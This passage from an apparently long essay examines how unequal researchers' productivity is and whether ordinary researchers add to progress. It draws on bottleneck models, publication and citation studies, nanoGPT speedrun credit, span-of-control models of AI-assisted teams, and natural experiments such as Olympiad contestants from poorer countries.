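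AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the existing ones know. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so diversity matters here as it did in the apple-picking example. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He adds that AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones, because developers can change a model far more than anyone can change a brain.

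Nobody knows where the ceiling is. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred agents and that the teams' scores rose with diminishing returns. Either a constant λ below 1 or a slow approach to a ceiling would produce this pattern. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits agents' scores with a curve that levels off as the number of agents grows, but that isn't evidence for a ceiling on progress, because the scores cannot go above 100.

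A new hire helps an ordinary laboratory only if there is useful work for that person to do. If its researchers already spend much of their time waiting for results or finding out what colleagues are doing, better tools may be worth more than another researcher, even an excellent one.

### Tasks that do not improve

A ceiling on research labour is one kind of bottleneck. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a more general account of them. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, who wrote *Recipes and Economic Growth*.) He treats a research project as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code, running experiments and analysing results. The rate of progress depends on a kind of average of the output at each task:

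progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Z is what the project is trying to improve, r is the output at a task, ζ is a constant, and φ has the same role as in the idea production function. The parameter θ measures how well high output at one task makes up for low output at another. If θ were 1, the formula would give an ordinary average, and very high output at one task could compensate for poor output elsewhere. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so the weak tasks count for more. At −1 the formula gives a harmonic mean, and as θ becomes more negative, the result approaches the output of the worst task.

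If two equally important tasks have outputs of 1 and 4, their harmonic mean is 1.6. Doubling the stronger output to 8 raises the mean by 11%, but raising the weaker one from 1 to 1.5 raises it by 36%. In a laboratory with brilliant theorists and poor software, an average engineer might therefore add more than another brilliant theorist, even if that engineer would be a poor substitute for a star in theoretical work.

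Benjamin Jones uses the model to calculate the "marginal return to intelligence", a term based on a phrase of Dario Amodei's. Machines of all kinds and other non-labour inputs together account for about a third of research spending. For a small improvement in the machines, the return equals this share, so making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by about a third of a percent. The return falls as the machines improve, because the other tasks increasingly limit progress.

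If θ is −1 and machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. The perfect machines remove a third of what was slowing the project down, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. They also free a third of the budget, so the laboratory can spend 1.5 times as much on the remaining tasks, which multiplies the speed by 1.5 again. If AI does half of the machine tasks and microscopes, buildings and the like do the rest, infinitely capable AI makes progress just 1.44 times as fast.

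The same formula implies a limit on what a star can add at a single task. If choosing experiments takes 10% of a laboratory's budget, doing it infinitely well would speed up progress by about 23%. This probably understates the value of taste. Someone who chooses better experiments also makes the coding, computing power and analysis more valuable, because less of each goes into ideas that fail. Taste may be closer to a multiplier on the whole project than to one task among many, in which case the 23% limit doesn't apply.

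To show how strong the bottlenecks are in practice, Benjamin Jones cites an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. These estimates come from differences between the people on a team, so they bear directly on whether a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that calculation alone was never enough, but weaker evidence about a fixed θ, because faster tools also lead people to attempt new tasks, some of which only humans can do.

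The number of tasks that improve matters more than how much each one improves. If perfect machines took over a quarter of the research tasks humans now do, progress could be at most four times as fast under the same assumptions. If they took over 90%, the limit would be 225 times. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. They and Jones disagree more about how soon the remaining tasks will be automated than about the mechanism. Until then, people who can do those tasks become more valuable, whether or not they are star researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit on research capacity from the tasks that only humans can do, and this limit holds even with unlimited computing power.

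### When taste can matter at all

Epoch AI's argument for stars relies on taste, so it holds only if some experiments look more promising than others before anyone runs them. Cunningham's undated draft, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, explains when this is possible. He imagines every possible design as a location on a map and its quality as the height of the ground there. Researchers can learn the height of a location only by testing the design.

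On a random landscape, you can't use the height of one spot to predict the height of any other. Cunningham's examples are discovering new species and mapping a genome. The only skill in choosing a spot is remembering which ones people have already tried. Beyond that, even a researcher with excellent taste does no better than chance, though researchers can still differ in how quickly and carefully they run tests. Two people who each test ten spots can fully replace one person who tests twenty.

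On a rugged landscape, nearby spots have similar heights but distant ones are unrelated. The best guess about an untested spot's height then depends only on its tested neighbours. Cunningham thinks a fairly simple rule can make that guess, so exceptional intelligence still adds little.

A regular landscape has a hidden structure that connects distant spots. Someone who works out that structure can use all the earlier results to predict what lies far away, and people who predict better will choose better experiments. Cunningham's examples are protein folding, the search for candidate drugs and the optimisation of algorithms. The last example supports the view that taste is important in AI research, but he offers no measurements to show that algorithms belong in this group.

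Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, treat generating hypotheses as prediction over a vast number of possible combinations. On this view, taste is the accuracy of those predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 possible experiments, ten of them would succeed, and the laboratory can run twenty. Choosing at random gives 0.2 successes on average. If a researcher can narrow the field to 100 candidates that include eight of the ten good ones, the average rises to 1.6, which would take 160 experiments chosen at random. On a random landscape, nobody could draw up such a list, because any 100 candidates would contain one good one on average.

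Taste is therefore worth most when the landscape has structure and tests are expensive. If experiments became cheap enough for the laboratory to run all 1,000, it would find all ten successes without taste.

In Kortum's basic model, ideas are random draws, so a researcher's taste makes no difference. Cunningham points out that, under this model, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Real search is usually more directed. The model may still describe the average result of many searches well, but we can't use it to tell whether better judgement could have made them shorter.

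A star can also make taste less necessary. Newton's mechanics lets any competent engineer predict whether a bridge will stand without relying on a gifted builder's instinct. If AI researchers turn their intuitions about which experiments to run into written rules, ordinary researchers can choose nearly as well as the people who discovered the rules. A star's value then depends on how quickly others can learn what the star knows.

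### What would have to be measured

Most of these disagreements depend on quantities that someone could measure, though much of the data is inside companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish what they spend on computing power for experiments, by area and over time. This would help show how much a shortage of computing power limits automated research. To measure the ceiling on parallel work, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. Fixing the time helps distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the problem getting harder as people make progress on it.

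| Quantity | Why it matters | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| How many insights equally good researchers have in common | If they have nearly all of them in common, as in Epoch AI's example, several cannot replace one who is better | Show them the same results separately and compare what they conclude |
| The share of improvements that ordinary researchers never find | This sets the limit on an ordinary team in the model by Cunningham and Shetty | Let a team work until it stops making progress, then give the problem to a star |
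| The group size at which another researcher adds nothing, and how far better tools raise it | Below this size a constant λ may work well, but above it Trammell's ceiling takes over | Give groups of different sizes the same problem and deadline, then repeat with better tools |
| θ, the strength of bottlenecks between tasks | The lower it is, the less a star at one task can make up for weakness at the others, as Benjamin Jones argues | Change the effort on one task, hold the others fixed and record the effect on the whole project |
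| How much better than chance researchers can predict which experiments will succeed | On Cunningham's random landscape nobody can, so taste has no value | Collect predictions from stars and ordinary researchers before the experiments run |

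## How unequal researchers' output is: publication and code records

Most of the quantities just listed would have to come from inside laboratories. Counting what each person has produced is much easier because papers and code carry names, and people have been making such counts for a century. The counts are very unequal, but only part of that inequality comes from differences between people.

### Lotka's law and Price's rule

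In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 chemists in an index for 1907 to 1916, and the contributions of 1,325 physicists in a history of physics. About 60% of people contributed once, and the number with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one (Coile 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). For 1,000 authors, this rule predicts 608 with one paper, 152 with two, 68 with three and 64 with ten or more. The exponent varies a little. Lotka's best fit for the chemists was 1.888, and *Lotka's law* (Black 2004) describes it as often nearly 2.

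The exponent of 2 applies to the share of people with exactly n papers. The share with n *or more* falls roughly as 1/n, which corresponds to α = 1 in the Pareto formula used earlier. That is a heavier tail than any case in the tables above.

Lotka credited each chemistry paper to its senior author only, and anyone who published nothing is missing from his data.

In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed, as a rule of thumb, that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. That is about 32 people in a field of 1,000 and 100 in a field of 10,000. By this rule, growing from 1,000 to 10,000 authors would add only 68 people to the group that writes half of the papers, which seems like strong evidence that most newcomers matter little.

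Price's rule follows from Lotka's law only if there is no limit on how much one person can write. For 32 out of 1,000 authors to produce half of the papers, the most prolific has to write about 600. In a field of 10,000 authors, that number rises to about 6,000. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the group that writes half is about 75 people in a field of 1,000 and 750 in a field of 10,000, so it grows in proportion to the field. Nicholls (1988) tested the rule on real author data in *Price's Square Root Law* and found little support for it.

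### Shockley's laboratories

In a 1957 study of research laboratories, Shockley found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. The logarithm of the publication rate was close to normally distributed, and he proposed that this was because skills multiply, as described earlier. He also suggested that output might rise steeply with the number of ideas a scientist can keep in mind at once.

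If a scientist at the cutoff for the top 2.5% produces fifty times as much as one at the cutoff for the bottom 2.5%, the standard deviation of log output is about 1. This is the middle case in the earlier tables, in which the top 1% produce 9% of the total.

Pay was much less unequal than output. Shockley found that a researcher had to produce 30% to 50% more to earn 10% more. If that relationship held at every level of output, someone who produced ten times as much would earn only about twice as much.

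Publishing a paper depends on chance as well as skill, including whether the equipment works, whether a supervisor suggests a good topic and whether the referees are sympathetic. If those chances multiply, even equally skilled scientists will have lognormal output. The lognormal shape therefore doesn't show that the multiplied factors are skills, though Shockley thought it reflected some fairly fundamental mental attribute.

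### Is it a power law?

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, looked for the same pattern in 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A Pareto distribution fitted better than a normal distribution in 94% of the samples. Most of the people (490,185) were researchers, who averaged fewer than two papers each (943,224 in total).

This is good evidence against a bell curve but weak evidence for a power law. Nobody can publish fewer than zero papers and most people publish few, so almost any skewed curve would have fit better than a bell curve. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) objected in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the choice of measures and samples had produced much of the skew. For example, if you study only people who published in leading journals, you see only the upper end of the distribution.

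Aguinis later helped run a better test. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared several skewed and symmetric distributions in 229 samples. In 75% of the samples, a distribution with an exponential tail, which eventually thins out faster than a Pareto or lognormal tail, explained the data best.

Even if output is exponentially distributed, the top 1% of researchers produce 5.6% of the total. The dispute over the distribution's shape matters more for the very best researchers. Growing a field from 1,000 to 10,000 people with random entry makes the best one about a third better if ability is exponentially distributed, but more than three times as good if it follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2.

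### The nanoGPT speedrun

A paper count is a poor measure of how much each paper advanced its field. The nanoGPT speedrun, the public training competition mentioned earlier, comes closer to measuring progress. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, and each record is the shortest time so far. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

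By October 2026, nearly 100 improvements had brought the record down to 39.9 seconds. That month Brunborg reported a run of 6.7 seconds in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). He used processors that had been mostly idle to build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

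To credit a change, take the logarithm of its speed-up as a share of the logarithm of the total speed-up:

share = ln(time before ÷ time after) / ln(first time ÷ latest time)

Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. It accounts for 0.232/3.449, or about 7%, of the progress up to March 2026.

Logarithms are necessary because there is less and less time left to save. A 3% cut saved 81 seconds at the start and would have saved under 3 seconds in March 2026. Paired Head Attention, a later invention, cut the time from 112.7 seconds to 109.2. It gets 0.9% of the credit when measured in logarithms but only 0.13% when measured in seconds saved.

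The competition's repository, *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), by Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, lists the contributors to each record. The table below covers records up to October 2025, when the record time was 2.345 minutes. It splits credit for each record equally among the people listed and does not adjust for changes in the timing rules.

| Contributor | Records | Share of log speed-up | Largest single item |
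|---|---|---|---|
| Keller Jordan | 10 | 41.0% | Tuned learning rate and rotary embeddings (12.1%) |
| Braden Koszarsky | 3 | 15.5% | Switch to the FlexAttention library (12.0%) |
| @Grad62304977 | 4 | 13.1% | Half of a bundle of architecture changes (6.4%) |
| You Jiacheng | 5 | 8.2% | Lower-precision arithmetic and other changes (2.6%) |
| @classiclarryd | 9 | 4.5% | Architecture change and tuning (1.2%) |
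| Jeremy Bernstein | 1 | 3.9% | Half of Muon (3.9%) |
| 18 others | | 13.8% | |

Two of the 24 contributors account for more than half of the progress, and the bottom 14 share about 3%. This is more concentrated than Price's rule would predict, which is that five people account for half.

The shares and the ranking depend on how records are counted, though. If every contributor to a joint record got full credit for it, Jordan's share would be 60% instead of 41%. If the count started in May 2025, @classiclarryd would have 54% and Jordan about 10%. The competition was a year old by then, and @classiclarryd had not set any of the earlier records. The most productive contributor of that period therefore joined late, after others had already found the easy gains.

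Brunborg's run accounts for 30% of all the log progress from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds, and lowers Muon's share to just under 4%. A measurement of the inequality a month earlier would have missed this contribution, which is the largest. When the tail is this heavy, a few dozen people are too few for a stable estimate of how much the best contribute. Some of the gain also came from a resource that other contestants had not used. Brunborg's table draws on 37 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the October 2025 record trained on 0.73 billion.

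### Why shares of a record can mislead

When two changes fix the same weakness, whoever makes the first one gets too much credit. Suppose either change alone would cut training from 30 minutes to 20, and both together would cut it to 18. Whichever change is added first gets 79% of the credit, and the other gets 21%. Averaging over both orders would give each 50%, but that requires someone to rerun the training with each change removed.

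The list also credits people who import ideas rather than those who first had them. METR sorted the 77 records by where their main ideas came from. Imported techniques made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and inventions 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for 55% of the progress and inventions for 14%, about half of which comes from Muon. Cunningham and Shetty point out that the largest step in those records came from bundling several known techniques. Koszarsky's biggest item was essentially a move to a newly released library, whose developers get no credit in the table.

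The competition's second track, for a larger model, is an extreme case. Jordan cut the time from a baseline of 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes in one step by scaling up the methods from the small track. He accounts for 93% of the second track's progress up to April 2025 under the formula, although his run reused work by everyone who had contributed to the small track.

None of these shares measures marginal value. When a new version of PyTorch, the software the contestants use, cut the time by 8%, Jordan got the credit for upgrading. Without him, another contestant would probably have upgraded within days, so his marginal contribution was a few days' head start. Muon would have been much harder to replace, and METR notes that the developers of two far larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it.

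The value of speedrun improvements at larger scale is uncertain. *Modded-NanoGPT* acknowledges that some of the methods are unlikely to scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that none of the methods clearly belongs among the innovations whose benefits grow strongly with model size, as the transformer's did. If a few such innovations drive most progress at the frontier, contributions there could be more unequal than in the speedrun. The same analysis finds that most records on the larger track were modest improvements, and takes this as support for the view that a few great algorithms matter most. But this is evidence about algorithms rather than researchers, and one algorithm can have many authors, as the transformer did with eight.

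### How equal people can produce apparent stars

Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers each complete ten projects. Each project has a 90% chance of being worth 1, a 9% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth 100. About 96 people will have at least one project worth 100, and together they will produce 41% of the group's total output. About four people will have two or more such projects, and each of them will produce around eleven times as much as the median researcher.

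The four researchers whom an employer would see as stars from these records can each expect to produce 28 over the next ten projects, the same as everyone else.

Luck can also build on itself. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, Price proposed that success breeds success and showed that this could produce Lotka's law. In a simple version, everyone writes one paper. Someone with n papers then writes another with probability n/(n + 1), and otherwise stops for good. The probability is 1/2 after the first paper, 2/3 after the second and 9/10 after the ninth, perhaps because published authors find it easier to get grants and students. Multiplying these probabilities gives the share of people who write at least n papers:

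1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (n − 1)/n = 1/n

The share of authors who write exactly n papers is 1/(n(n + 1)), which is close to an inverse square when n is large. Half write only one paper, 10% write at least ten, and 1% write at least a hundred. These authors were all identical at the start, so we can't tell from a good fit to Lotka's law whether ability or accumulated luck produced the inequality.

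Unequal resources have a similar effect. A researcher with ten times as much computing power can run ten times as many experiments, and will have more successes without choosing experiments any better. The speedrun fixes the hardware for the final run, but not for the trial runs before it. METR points out that failed attempts aren't recorded, so we can't tell whether a contestant with five records had better ideas than one with a single record or just tried more ideas.

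Joint work is also hard to credit to individuals. The list credits Muon to Jordan and Bernstein. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested Muon's core numerical method, which dates to work by Günther Schulz in 1933, and many of the design choices came from an earlier image-recognition competition. Lotka's count of senior authors goes further and credits a team's whole paper to one person. If assistants make a senior scientist more productive, this method counts their help as the senior scientist's ability.

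If output is ability times independent luck, the variances of the two logarithms add up. Take a log standard deviation of 1 for output, as in the reading of Shockley's data above. If luck accounts for half of the variance, the figure for ability is 0.71, and the top 1% have about 5% of total ability instead of 9%. If luck accounts for three quarters, it is 0.5 and their share is 3.4%, similar to the share of output that Daniel and Todd give for the top 1% in jobs such as cook. ("Luck" here includes resources and misplaced credit.)

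Counts can also hide differences in ability. In a simple count of records, Muon has the same weight as record 18, which lowered one constant from 30 to 15. A scientist who writes a few very important papers can look less productive than one who writes many minor ones. One way to separate ability from luck is to see whether the same people do well again on new projects.

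## Whether ordinary researchers help the best ones: citation and collaboration studies

Even a researcher who does well on project after project may owe part of that record to other people. Ordinary researchers add more than their own output if they supply the best researchers with results and tools and save them time. But if the best researchers build mainly on one another's work, an average hire may add little beyond their own output.

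### The Ortega hypothesis

In *The Revolt of the Masses*, the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre". The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole turned this remark into the Ortega hypothesis, which is that the small discoveries of many average scientists prepare the way for great ones. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, is that leading scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists.

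Ortega probably didn't believe the hypothesis named after him. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, point out that he never divided scientists into an elite and the rest. He thought all modern scientists were mediocre because they were specialists, and he called the specialist a "learned ignoramus".

Jonathan and Stephen Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, tested the idea on physics. They took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. According to the blog Nintil, 60% of the references went to people in the top nine departments, who made up 21% of physicists, and 70% went to people with at least one award, who made up 26%. On average, a physicist in a top department therefore received between five and six times as many of these references as one elsewhere, though physicists outside those departments still received 40%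 of the total.

Less important papers also relied disproportionately on the elite. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists. They noted that 47% of the articles *Physical Review* published in 1963 received at most one citation in 1966. Dixon (1972) went further in *Shoddy research*, published in the *Spectator*, claiming that many papers have no influence on science at all, but a count of one year's citations can't support that claim.

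The Coles accepted that star scientists need some work by lesser-known ones, but argued that many other people could have done it. This is their best argument, and it doesn't depend on the exact shares. If Murray Gell-Mann, a leading particle physicist, cites an obscure measurement, the measurement may be essential even though the person who made it is easy to replace. Ordinary work can have a high average value while one more ordinary researcher adds almost nothing. The argument fails if everyone who could do the work is already busy, because the star then has to wait or do it personally.

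Stephen Cole later changed his mind about reducing the number of scientists. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, followed physicists who became assistant professors between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose and then fell. Of those hired in the first three years, 45% received no citations over 11 years. But the share of each cohort whose work others cited stayed roughly constant, so larger cohorts contained more useful physicists. This is evidence that a larger pool contains more good people, which would make extra hiring valuable even if ordinary physicists didn't help the best ones.

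Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, ran a much larger test. They ranked about 870,000 papers from 2003, and the work published since 1996 that those papers cited (9.8 million references), by citations in the five years after publication. They reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis were true, top papers and middling papers would cite middling work equally often. Instead, papers in the top 1% cited earlier top-1% papers more often, and middling ones less often, than weaker papers did.

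This pattern appeared in all four broad fields studied. It was strong in the life and health sciences but much weaker in the social sciences and in the physical sciences, the group that includes computer science.

Bornmann and colleagues also tested whether authors simply cite papers that are already famous. They repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, whose eventual success the citing authors could hardly have known, and the results barely changed. But the citing authors would still have known which researchers were famous. A fashionable topic could also produce the same pattern, because its papers cite one another and all collect many citations.

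A bigger problem is that the test compares top papers with other papers, while the Ortega hypothesis is about what top papers depend on. Suppose top papers give 40% of their references to top work and 30% to middling work, while ordinary papers give 20% and 45%. The Newton hypothesis passes the test, even though almost a third of the top papers' references are to middling work. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that top papers cite a good deal of middling work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it.

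### What reference lists leave out

Reference lists omit much of the help that ordinary researchers might give, just as the speedrun's record list omits the developers of PyTorch. A scientist who relies on a result that three other groups have confirmed will often cite only the original. Failed attempts mostly go unpublished, even though hearing about one can save a colleague a month of work. Referees are usually anonymous, so papers can't cite them for their help.

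Bornmann and colleagues note that Ortega was writing about experimental science, where technical support matters a lot, whereas Newton was describing his own theoretical work. Their data are therefore better suited to finding the kind of debt Newton described.

Citation studies also leave out teaching. The Coles replied that elite scientists mostly train one another. They pointed out that 80% of American Nobel laureates had doctorates from nine universities. This figure covers only doctoral training, and the most promising students may have chosen those universities in the first place.

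The omissions don't all favor ordinary researchers. Nintil gives the example of PCR, a standard method for copying DNA. If every paper that used it cited its inventors, citations would be even more concentrated.

References can also credit the wrong person. Hoerman and Nowicke found that the Coles had given the wrong page numbers for Ortega's remark and altered its wording, and that later authors repeated such errors. Those later authors cited Ortega, whose book they had probably never opened, but they got the idea from the Coles.

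### Who gains from whom

Acknowledgments record some of the help that reference lists miss. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, used the acknowledgments in *Journal of Immunology* papers to measure how helpful immunologists were, then looked at what happened to their coauthors' work after they died. He compared 149 immunologists who died with 149 similar ones who didn't. He classed immunologists as having high output if they were in the top 5% in at least one year, and as often thanked if they were in the top 20% for acknowledgments in at least one year.

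| Group | Own output | Thanked by others | Deaths | Change in coauthors' output, compared with nonstars' coauthors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-stars | High | Often | 35 | −16% |
| Mavens | Average | Often | 28 | −14% |
| Lone wolves | High | Average | 17 | No clear change |
| Nonstars | Average | Average | 69 | (baseline) |

These figures weight papers by journal standing and exclude papers coauthored with the person who died. Mavens had published about half as many papers as lone wolves, but coauthors' weighted output fell more after a maven died than after a lone wolf did. A laboratory that hires on publication records alone could therefore miss the people who help their colleagues most.

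After a nonstar researcher died, coauthors wrote about 12% fewer papers, but their output did not clearly fall when papers were weighted by journal standing. Ordinary collaborators may therefore have helped mainly with less influential papers.

The estimates also differed by the kind of help. The death of someone whom others often thanked for advice and criticism reduced coauthors' weighted output by about 15%. The estimated drop was only 4% for technical assistance, and Oettl suggests that such help is easier to replace, much as the Coles had argued. But the margin of error on the 4% estimate runs from a 17% fall to a 10% rise, so technical help could matter as much as advice. The people in the sample were also publishing scientists, so the study gives little evidence about technicians.

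Oettl didn't test whether the coauthors who lost a helper were stars themselves. Only 93 of his roughly 19,000 pairs involved a coauthor who was also one of the scientists under study. The results show that helpful people improve their coauthors' work, even when their own output is average, but they don't show how much an average researcher improves a star's work.

*How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) measured the benefit in the other direction, from the star to everyone else. It followed 140 evolutionary biology departments from 1980 to 2008. Of these, 106 hired a star, defined as someone in the top 10% by citation-weighted publications. After the star arrived, output per scientist rose by about 46%, not counting the star's own work.

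Most of the gain came from new recruits, whose average quality (measured by their earlier publications) rose by 64%. The scientists already in the department did not improve overall. Output roughly doubled among those who had previously cited the star, but they were only 9% of the existing staff. In the top 25 departments, the existing scientists' output fell by almost half, perhaps because resources they would otherwise have had went to the star and the new recruits.

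A department might also hire a star because the department is already improving or has new money. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign of improvement before the star arrived, and no comparable rise in developmental biology at the same universities. They are still cautious about calling the effect causal.

The gain was large for one department, but the better recruits mostly came from other universities, so the field as a whole may have gained little. Similarly, an AI company that hires a star to attract other good people may get ahead of its competitors without speeding up AI research.

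The existing scientists' output includes papers written with the star, and collaboration accounts for much of their gain. Some of the apparent help from the star could therefore be the star's own work on those papers, or help the existing scientists gave the star, which this design doesn't measure.

The closest evidence on whether others help stars comes from finance. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, which found that star security analysts performed worse after changing firms. The decline was smaller if they joined a firm with better capabilities or brought former teammates along. Stars in that profession therefore seem to depend on the people around them, but an established team that knows how a star works is much harder to replace than one average assistant.

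### Directing more hands

A star researcher might need other people's labor more than their ideas. In span-of-control models, a leader decides what to do and a team carries it out, so a team member's value depends on the leader's judgement. The idea production function leaves out this dependence.

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, gives a simple version:

laboratory output = C^(1−β) × X^β

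C is the leader's judgement, X is the amount of work the team does, and β, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the returns to more work diminish. Returns diminish because the leader has a fixed amount of attention, and each additional project gets less of it.

If β is 0.6, as in Fourie's benchmark, an extra team member adds about 2.5 times as much (10^0.4) under a leader with ten times the judgement, provided the teams are the same size. An average researcher can therefore contribute far more in a star's group than elsewhere.

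That advantage disappears once both leaders have hired until the next person would add only as much as they cost. The better leader then has a team ten times larger, but the last hire adds the same amount in both laboratories. An average hire is therefore especially valuable to a star whose team is still too small. This could happen because of a fixed headcount, a limited budget or a shortage of applicants. The model also assumes that a leader can apply the same judgement to any number of projects, so it may overstate how large a star's team should be.

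AI changes the demand for team members in two ways. It takes over some of their tasks, but it also makes the remaining work cheaper, so the leader can take on more. Suppose a leader starts with ten team members, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, and β is again 0.6. Fourie's equations then give:

| Share of the team's tasks that AI does | Work carried out (start = 1) | Human team members |
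|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 22 |
| 80% | 24 | 48 |
| 93% | 93 | 65 |
| 99% | 255 | 25 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

The human team grows until AI does about 93% of the tasks and then shrinks quickly. If 10% of the tasks always needed a person, the team would grow to about 64 and stay there. If AI cost more than 60% as much as a person, the team would never grow.

Fourie used METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete to estimate when the peak would come in fields where AI could eventually do all the team's work. The median estimate is early 2027 if researchers adopt AI immediately and mid-2028 if adoption takes time. If AI's share of the tasks it could do is capped somewhere between 80% and 100%, there is only about a 50% chance of a peak.

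Fourie scored 30 fields by how much physical work their papers involved. He predicts that team sizes will peak first in the seven fields with the least physical work, which include number theory and theoretical computer science. Artificial intelligence has the tenth least. Under his benchmark figures, its teams would grow without later shrinking, but the cutoff between fields whose teams shrink and those whose teams don't is very sensitive to his assumptions. Physical work is also a crude measure of what only people can do.

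So far the data neither support nor refute the model. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through December 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on how many coauthors they had. He thinks it was too early to see one, since researchers began using coding agents widely only at the end of that year. The model assumes that AI never improves on the leader's judgement and that pay doesn't change when demand for team members does.

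### Measuring an assistant's effect on a star

To measure what an average assistant adds to a star's output, a study would have to identify stars from their earlier work and randomly give assistants to some of them. Without randomization, the stars with the most promising projects would probably get the most help, which would make the assistants look more useful than they are. The study would also have to choose assistants who looked average when they were hired. Finally, it would have to count all of the star's work, including projects the assistant never touched, because an assistant may free up time for those projects or take time away from them by needing supervision.

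A large enough study would be hard to arrange. If an assistant raises a star's output by 10%, and output typically varies by about 50% for other reasons, a reliable test would need about 430 stars with an extra assistant and 430 without. According to the estimate Fortune relayed, only about 2,000 people in the world can push frontier AI research forward.

No published study appears to have done this, for AI or for any other science. A large laboratory could start by choosing by lottery which of its research leads gets the next new hire, and giving some of the others computing power that costs as much as the hire. It would then learn whether its best people are short of help or of something else.

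## What happened when access to research changed: natural experiments

Governments have sometimes expelled scientists or closed and opened borders, changing the supply of researchers more than any laboratory could. Economists treat such events as natural experiments when they affect some researchers and not others for reasons unrelated to the research. They can then use the unaffected researchers to estimate what would have happened without the event.

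What we can learn from a natural experiment depends on who joined the field. Established stars who move to another country were already doing research, so their move doesn't enlarge the world's pool of researchers. Average entrants, such as the extra students admitted when Denmark expanded doctoral training, join a field that may already have recruited the most able people. We can test whether the field has been missing exceptional people only when those who could do the work, but lacked the schooling, money or permission, are able to join.

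### Mathematical talent in poor countries

To find excluded talent, we need a measure of ability that is taken before people's careers begin and is comparable across countries. The International Mathematical Olympiad comes close. Each country sends up to six teenagers, who all attempt the same six problems for a maximum of 42 points. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000.

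Even in this small elite, higher scores predicted more later work. Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. About 22% of all contestants earned such a doctorate, compared with about a third of those who scored 11 points (one standard deviation) above average. Those higher scorers were also roughly twice as likely as the average contestant to be invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, as 1% of all contestants were. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten departments, but this ratio is imprecise because only about nine contestants won one.

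Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants with equal scores from richer and poorer countries. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries, and about half as likely to earn one from a top department. They published about 34% fewer papers and received about 56% fewer citations. The gap in papers was about 19% for lower-middle-income countries and 8% for upper-middle-income ones.

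This is a comparison with statistical controls, not an experiment, because contestants weren't randomly assigned places at good universities. Teenagers in poorer countries may train harder for the contest, in which case the same score would indicate less ability. They may also care less about mathematics and more about what a medal can do for them. Agarwal and Gaule can't rule this out, though they note that rich countries probably have better training. They also found no sign that medallists from poorer countries had gone into other academic fields or prominent industry jobs instead.

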